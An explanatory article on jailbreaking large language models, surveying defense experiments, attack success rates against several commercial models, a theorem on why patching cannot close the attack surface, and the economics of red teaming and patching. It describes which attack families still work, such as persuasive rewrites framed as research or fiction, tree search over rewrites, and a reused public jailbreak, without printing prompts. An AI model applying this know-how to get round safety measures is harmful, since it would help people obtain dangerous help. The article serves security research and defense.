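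$$L = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\left\| h_{\theta}(p_{\text{disguised}})[\ell,t]-h_{0}(p_{\text{plain}})[\ell,t]\right\|^{2}$$

Here $h_{\theta}$ and $h_0$ are the activations of the model being trained and the original model, $\ell$ indexes the layers, and $t$ indexes the shared tokens. When the loss $L$ is zero, the model is in the same internal state just before it answers either request. If the original model refuses the plain request, the trained model should refuse the disguised one. A second term applies the same loss to harmless prompts to limit side effects.

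For comparison, the researchers used the same pairs to train other copies of the models on outputs, teaching them to answer the disguised request with the original model's reply to the plain one. The researchers then trained a new attacker against each model and gave it up to 40 attempts per request. The table shows the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | No defense | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations |
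|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% |

Both defenses trained on the same fixed list, but their results differed widely on four of the five models. A defense's success apparently depends on what the model learns from an attack as well as on how new the attack is.

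A further test by Shah and colleagues suggests why. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers replaced that reasoning with text in favor of complying, generated by the undefended model. The models trained on activations still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained on outputs complied. Training on activations seems to determine the refusal before the reasoning starts, so replacing the reasoning has little effect.

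These success rates may not hold against a better-equipped attacker. The attacker was a model with 7 billion parameters that learned from about 1,800 attempts per target, and the researchers did not test attacks that use the target's internal parameters. Nasr and colleagues broke Circuit Breakers, which also works by changing activations, every time. The new method was much weaker against adaptive prompt injections, which succeeded in 37% to 96% of cases depending on the model. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 3 to 8 percentage points, compared with at most about 2.5 for training on outputs.

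### Three Claude models

The models in those experiments are small. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three large commercial models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. (Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.) Franco, who heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used an uncensored open-weight model to attack them with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

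| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial run) | not run |
| Tree search over many rewrites | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The static disguises included Base64, so the weakness that Wei and colleagues found in 2023 has largely been fixed, at least in the two models tested against it. The attacks that still work present a harmful request as legitimate, for example as research or fiction. That looks more like competing objectives than mismatched generalization, because the model can read the request and its training to be helpful favors an answer. Attackers also didn't need much persistence, since about half of the tree search's successes against the two Fable models came at its first step.

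Over the two attack families that all three models faced, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. The newest model was therefore the easiest to jailbreak. Part of Fable 5's advantage came from not responding at all. It returned some text for only 56% of the prompts, against 76% for Fable 5.1. Among prompts that drew a response, tree search succeeded at fairly similar rates, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. One-shot persuasion still separated them clearly, at 0.7% and 9.5%. (Silence is a perfectly good defense against an attacker, but it can also mean more over-refusal.)

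Franco had also switched to a newer attacker model before testing Fable 5.1, which could explain some of the difference. Franco doubts it explains all of it, because a stronger attacker should do better on every test, yet tree search on child-safety requests succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. But an attacker that writes better might have the biggest advantage in one-shot persuasion, where it gets no feedback and where the gap is largest. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this. The result is reasonable evidence that a new release can be less resistant to attacks than the previous one, but how much less is uncertain.

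Fable 5 did even better in tests by FAR.AI, a research organization that estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. Costs varied more than a hundredfold across the four models tested. These findings are compatible with Franco's because Franco counted single harmful answers on subjects from insults to malware, while FAR.AI looked for a method that worked reliably in a few especially dangerous areas. Franco also found Fable 5 very hard to break on cybersecurity, where only 0.28% of attacks succeeded.

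### An old jailbreak that still worked

Some jailbreaks succeed because nobody has patched them effectively, or perhaps at all. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China. The model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked every time without any changes and took about 15 minutes of effort.

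The refusals suggest that DeepSeek had trained the model to decline such requests. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company also tried to block the old jailbreak and failed, or never tried. Rerunning a public attack before release is one of the easiest tests, and developers can often patch a known jailbreak with a few examples. Anthropic, by comparison, patched the Fable 5 bypass within weeks. The DeepSeek result is therefore better evidence that the company neglected a patch than that patching has limits.

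Open weights make such neglect harder to correct. DeepSeek could still add a filter to its own online service, which the researchers used for all their attacks, but it cannot patch the copies that other people have already downloaded.

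## Can red teaming ever close the attack surface?

A model's attack surface is the set of all inputs that could make it fail, known or unknown. A developer could close it by making the model refuse every request, but the model would then be useless. The harder question is whether a developer can close it while the model still answers, say, 98% of harmless requests.

Developers already make models less useful in some subjects to shrink the attack surface. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that after Anthropic loosened the model's biology filters in August, they still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The filters therefore deny help with this work to virologists as well as would-be bioterrorists.

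During the Fable 5 withdrawal, US officials told WIRED that Anthropic would have to make the guardrails impossible to bypass before rereleasing the model, and security experts told the magazine that nobody could do this, according to The Executive Brief's *White House tells Anthropic to block jailbreaks for Fable 5 release*. The government lifted its controls on June 30 anyway, and Anthropic wrote the same day that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

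### The impossibility argument

The best-known theoretical case against closure comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of two components:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

$P$ is the probability the model gives to any piece of text. $P_-$ is a component that produces badly behaved text, $P_+$ is the well-behaved remainder, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. But a prompt changes the weights, because the model adapts its writing to whatever it has just read. After a prompt $s$, the weight of the bad component is

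$$w(s)=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}}$$

An attacker therefore wants text that is much more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two components stay distinguishable however long the text gets. Each new sentence in the style of the bad component then multiplies the odds in that component's favor by about $e^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how much the components differ.

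Take $\beta = 5$, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. The table compares a model whose bad component starts at one in a million with the same model after a patch has made that component a thousand times rarer. (The starting weights are invented.)

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of bad component, before patch | After patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.000015% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.0022% |
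| 3 | 77% | 0.33% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 33% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 98.6% |

On any ordinary test the patch would look like a triumph. An attacker who knows what to write needs one or two more sentences.

The theorem generalizes this. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and suppose that the bad component's average score never rises above some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. Then for any small margin $\varepsilon$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, and its length in sentences need be no more than

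$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

Because $\alpha$ sits inside a logarithm, making bad behavior rarer lengthens the required prompt only slowly. Drawing $n$ replies and keeping the best also has a small effect, since it adds $\log n$ inside the bracket. With 16 replies, as in Anthropic's 2022 study, and $\beta = 5$, the prompt grows by about half a sentence. However, the formula describes an attacker who already knows the right words, and in practice Anthropic's crowdworkers found this defense, called rejection sampling, the hardest to beat.

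Wolf and colleagues also tried the attack on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract its real bad component, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used the copy's writing as the prompt. The original model began behaving badly after roughly three sentences, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one more sentence. They also found signs that RLHF makes bad behavior rarer but more distinct, raising $\beta$ about fivefold compared with the model before safety training. If so, some of the benefit of a smaller $\alpha$ is lost, though they leave this as a conjecture.

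### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only if the model contains a component that behaves badly after every possible prompt and always remains distinct from the good component. A language model doesn't meet this condition just by giving almost any string of words some tiny probability. Any model can be split mathematically into two components, but whether a heavily trained model still contains a bad component of this kind has to be tested, and evidence from Llama 2 doesn't settle the question for the models of late 2026.

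The proof also applies only to a model with fixed parameters and no external safeguards. A safety classifier that blocks a reply reduces that reply's probability to exactly zero, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Attackers can target the classifier instead, and classifiers make mistakes, but any claim about such attacks needs a separate argument. Wolf and colleagues conclude that developers should look to methods that control a model while it runs.

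The guarantee covers bad output only in the next sentence, and an attacker who gets one insulting sentence has achieved much less than one who gets ten pages of correct laboratory instructions. No prompt can extract knowledge that a model doesn't have.

The theorem casts doubt on the common hope that repeated patching will eventually make harmful output so rare that nobody can elicit it. Training mostly makes harmful output rarer, but attackers may still be able to elicit rare output. The theorem doesn't show, however, that every useful system has a vulnerability.

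### What a clean test can prove

Testing runs into the same gap. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%$$

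The rule of three states that after $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. For 1,000 trials, the bound is about 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the team would need about three million attempts without a failure.

Even that bound assumes that the developer didn't use the same 1,000 prompts to build the latest patch, and that the judge is perfect. If the judge detects only half of the harmful replies, the bound doubles to about 0.6%.

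The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes test prompts are drawn at random from the same source as future prompts. This describes ordinary customers fairly well, since they run into failures by accident, but attackers search for them. In the table above, a random test would almost never turn up the bad component, while an attacker with the right four sentences would find it nearly every time. A random test that finds no failures therefore puts an upper bound on the rate of accidental failures, but it provides very little information about what a determined person can do.

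### How retries add up

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - 0.95^k$, which is 40% after ten attempts and 95.4% after 60. Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.5% lowers the figure after 60 attempts to 26%, but it still reaches 95% after about 600 attempts, which a script sending one request a second can make in ten minutes.

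The defender does better than the formula suggests because real attempts aren't independent. In the Red-TTT experiments, 8.5% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, 120 independent attempts would have broken almost every request, but the attackers that didn't learn broke only 55.9%. Presumably they could break some requests easily and others not at all, and retrying helps most where a weakness already exists.

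The developer can also limit retries. If it closes an account after ten suspicious attempts, an attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has less than a 5% chance per account. New accounts take money and effort to set up, particularly where the developer checks identities. Open-weight models lack this protection because users can run them as often as they like without being monitored.

### Making jailbreaks expensive

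Many software security professionals would find it odd to expect red teaming to close the attack surface, since they don't expect that of any other defense. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), of Microsoft's AI red team, cite the result by Wolf and colleagues and conclude that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They propose the usual goal of computer security, making an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. They compare prompt injections to buffer overflows, a class of software flaw notorious in the early 2000s that programmers never eliminated but have largely brought under control.

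The UK's AI Security Institute has some of the best public data on how long jailbreaks take, because it times its own experts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, said the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The team still broke every system it tested.

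The gains were uneven. Jailbreaking a model for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Davies said that one provider's latest model might take 30 minutes to break and another's five hours. More capable models weren't much safer, since capability test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Resistance seems to improve where developers work on it, as they have with biology.

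Figures from 2026 don't show another 40-fold jump. In May the team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and blocked them.

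The seven hours it took to find a universal jailbreak in 2025 are hard to compare with the six it took to get hacking tips in 2026, partly because attackers had improved in between. In February the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a defense takes just as long to break when attackers are better, it has improved. It's also possible that cyber safeguards were weaker than biological ones.

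Fable 5 may be the hardest model to jailbreak so far. Testing before launch, which Anthropic says took thousands of hours, found no universal jailbreak, and the company still knew of none on June 30. An independent red teamer announced one on July 24, but this should be treated as a claim until someone else reproduces the technique across a wide range of dangerous tasks.

A jailbreak that takes hours of expert work to find will be out of reach for a bored teenager and most petty criminals, but a foreign intelligence service can employ a whole department to look for one. The balance can also shift as both sides get more computing power. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues (2024) studied this with models trained on classification tasks, varying model size and the compute used for attacks and for adversarial training. Attacks succeeded steadily more often as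 the attacker used more compute, even against adversarially trained models, and for every model studied, extra compute helped the attacker more than the defender. Larger models did learn more from each adversarial example, and Howe and colleagues think this might give defenders the advantage in the long run. The models were fairly small and had no separate filters, so the study is more useful for showing how to compare attack and defense than for judging which is ahead now.

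### Patching quickly

Once an attacker finds a jailbreak, they can reuse it until someone patches it. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and the developer blocks it after ten uses, the work comes to 42 minutes per use. If the developer blocks it after 600 uses, the work comes to 42 seconds per use. A developer can therefore make jailbreaks less worthwhile either by making them harder to find or by patching them sooner.

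In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested how far the second approach can go. They had a language model generate many attacks similar to a few examples of a new jailbreak, sometimes only one, a step they call jailbreak proliferation. They then trained an input classifier on the generated attacks. With one example of each strategy, this cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on attacks of the same kind and more than 15 on unfamiliar variants, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests. The tests used 2024 models and attacks that didn't adapt to the new classifier, so the reductions would surely be smaller against an attacker who kept trying.

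Patching speed also depends on how soon the developer learns about the attack. A red teamer who wants credit will report it, but a criminal will keep quiet, so the developer has to spot the misuse in its own traffic. Anthropic has set up a reward program for reported cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and promised that a team will watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

Reports don't always lead to working patches. A researcher who worked with Carnegie Mellon's computer emergency team described seven jailbreaks in July, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked them "resolved". Shortly before the company's stock market listing, the researcher tried one again with the same prompts and it still worked, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of the researcher's article in IEEE Spectrum. This is one person's account, as is the claim that the company didn't answer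 follow-up messages.

### Grading severity

If some jailbreaks will always exist, developers need to decide which ones deserve a rushed patch. Anthropic published a draft scale for this in July, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding up scores on four axes:

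- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of its scores sets its minimum level. Reviewers may assign a higher level, for instance when no patch is likely soon or when the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another.

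Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have ranked as serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is sensible for a single finding, but the baseline includes other companies' models, so the same jailbreak scores lower for every company as all their models get better at hacking. Every company could truthfully report a minor bypass while attackers as a group grew much more capable. The baseline also favors Anthropic's side of the June dispute, since it would put the Amazon bypass at or near the bottom of the scale.

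A severity scale at least makes disagreements easier to locate. When a researcher claimed in June to have jailbroken Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. By that definition, getting the model past its conversational refusals didn't qualify. Under the usual, broader definition, it would qualify if the model had been trained to refuse. With a scale, the two sides could agree that it was a jailbreak and disagree about how severe it was.

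### Is it security theater?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) made the best-known criticism of red teaming as a whole in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They compared public accounts of red teaming in industry with the research literature and found little agreement on the purpose of the exercises, what the teams attacked, who did the attacking and with what resources, or what the developer did with the results. They think red teaming is valuable, but that offering it as a cure for every risk verges on security theater, which makes people feel safe without making them much safer.

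In the Microsoft team's paper, Bullwinkel and colleagues record each finding by the system attacked, the kind of person attacking, the technique, the underlying weakness and the harm that could follow, which is much of what Feffer and colleagues found missing. They also insist that red teaming can't replace standardized safety tests, since its purpose is to discover failures that nobody has thought to test for. The AI Security Institute's timings also address part of the criticism, because another team can check a claim like "seven hours for our experts".

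Many red-teaming results are still open to the criticism. An outsider can't tell from "thousands of hours" of testing how skilled the testers were or what they tried. Counts of working jailbreaks can also mislead. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, 0DIN, a company that pays for reports of jailbreaks, counted 130 jailbreaks from its catalog that worked against Claude Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Fable 5. Fable 5's withdrawal interrupted its tests, so 0DIN treats 11 as a minimum. The catalog also contains only known attacks, so the counts are a poor guide to how a model would fare against new ones.
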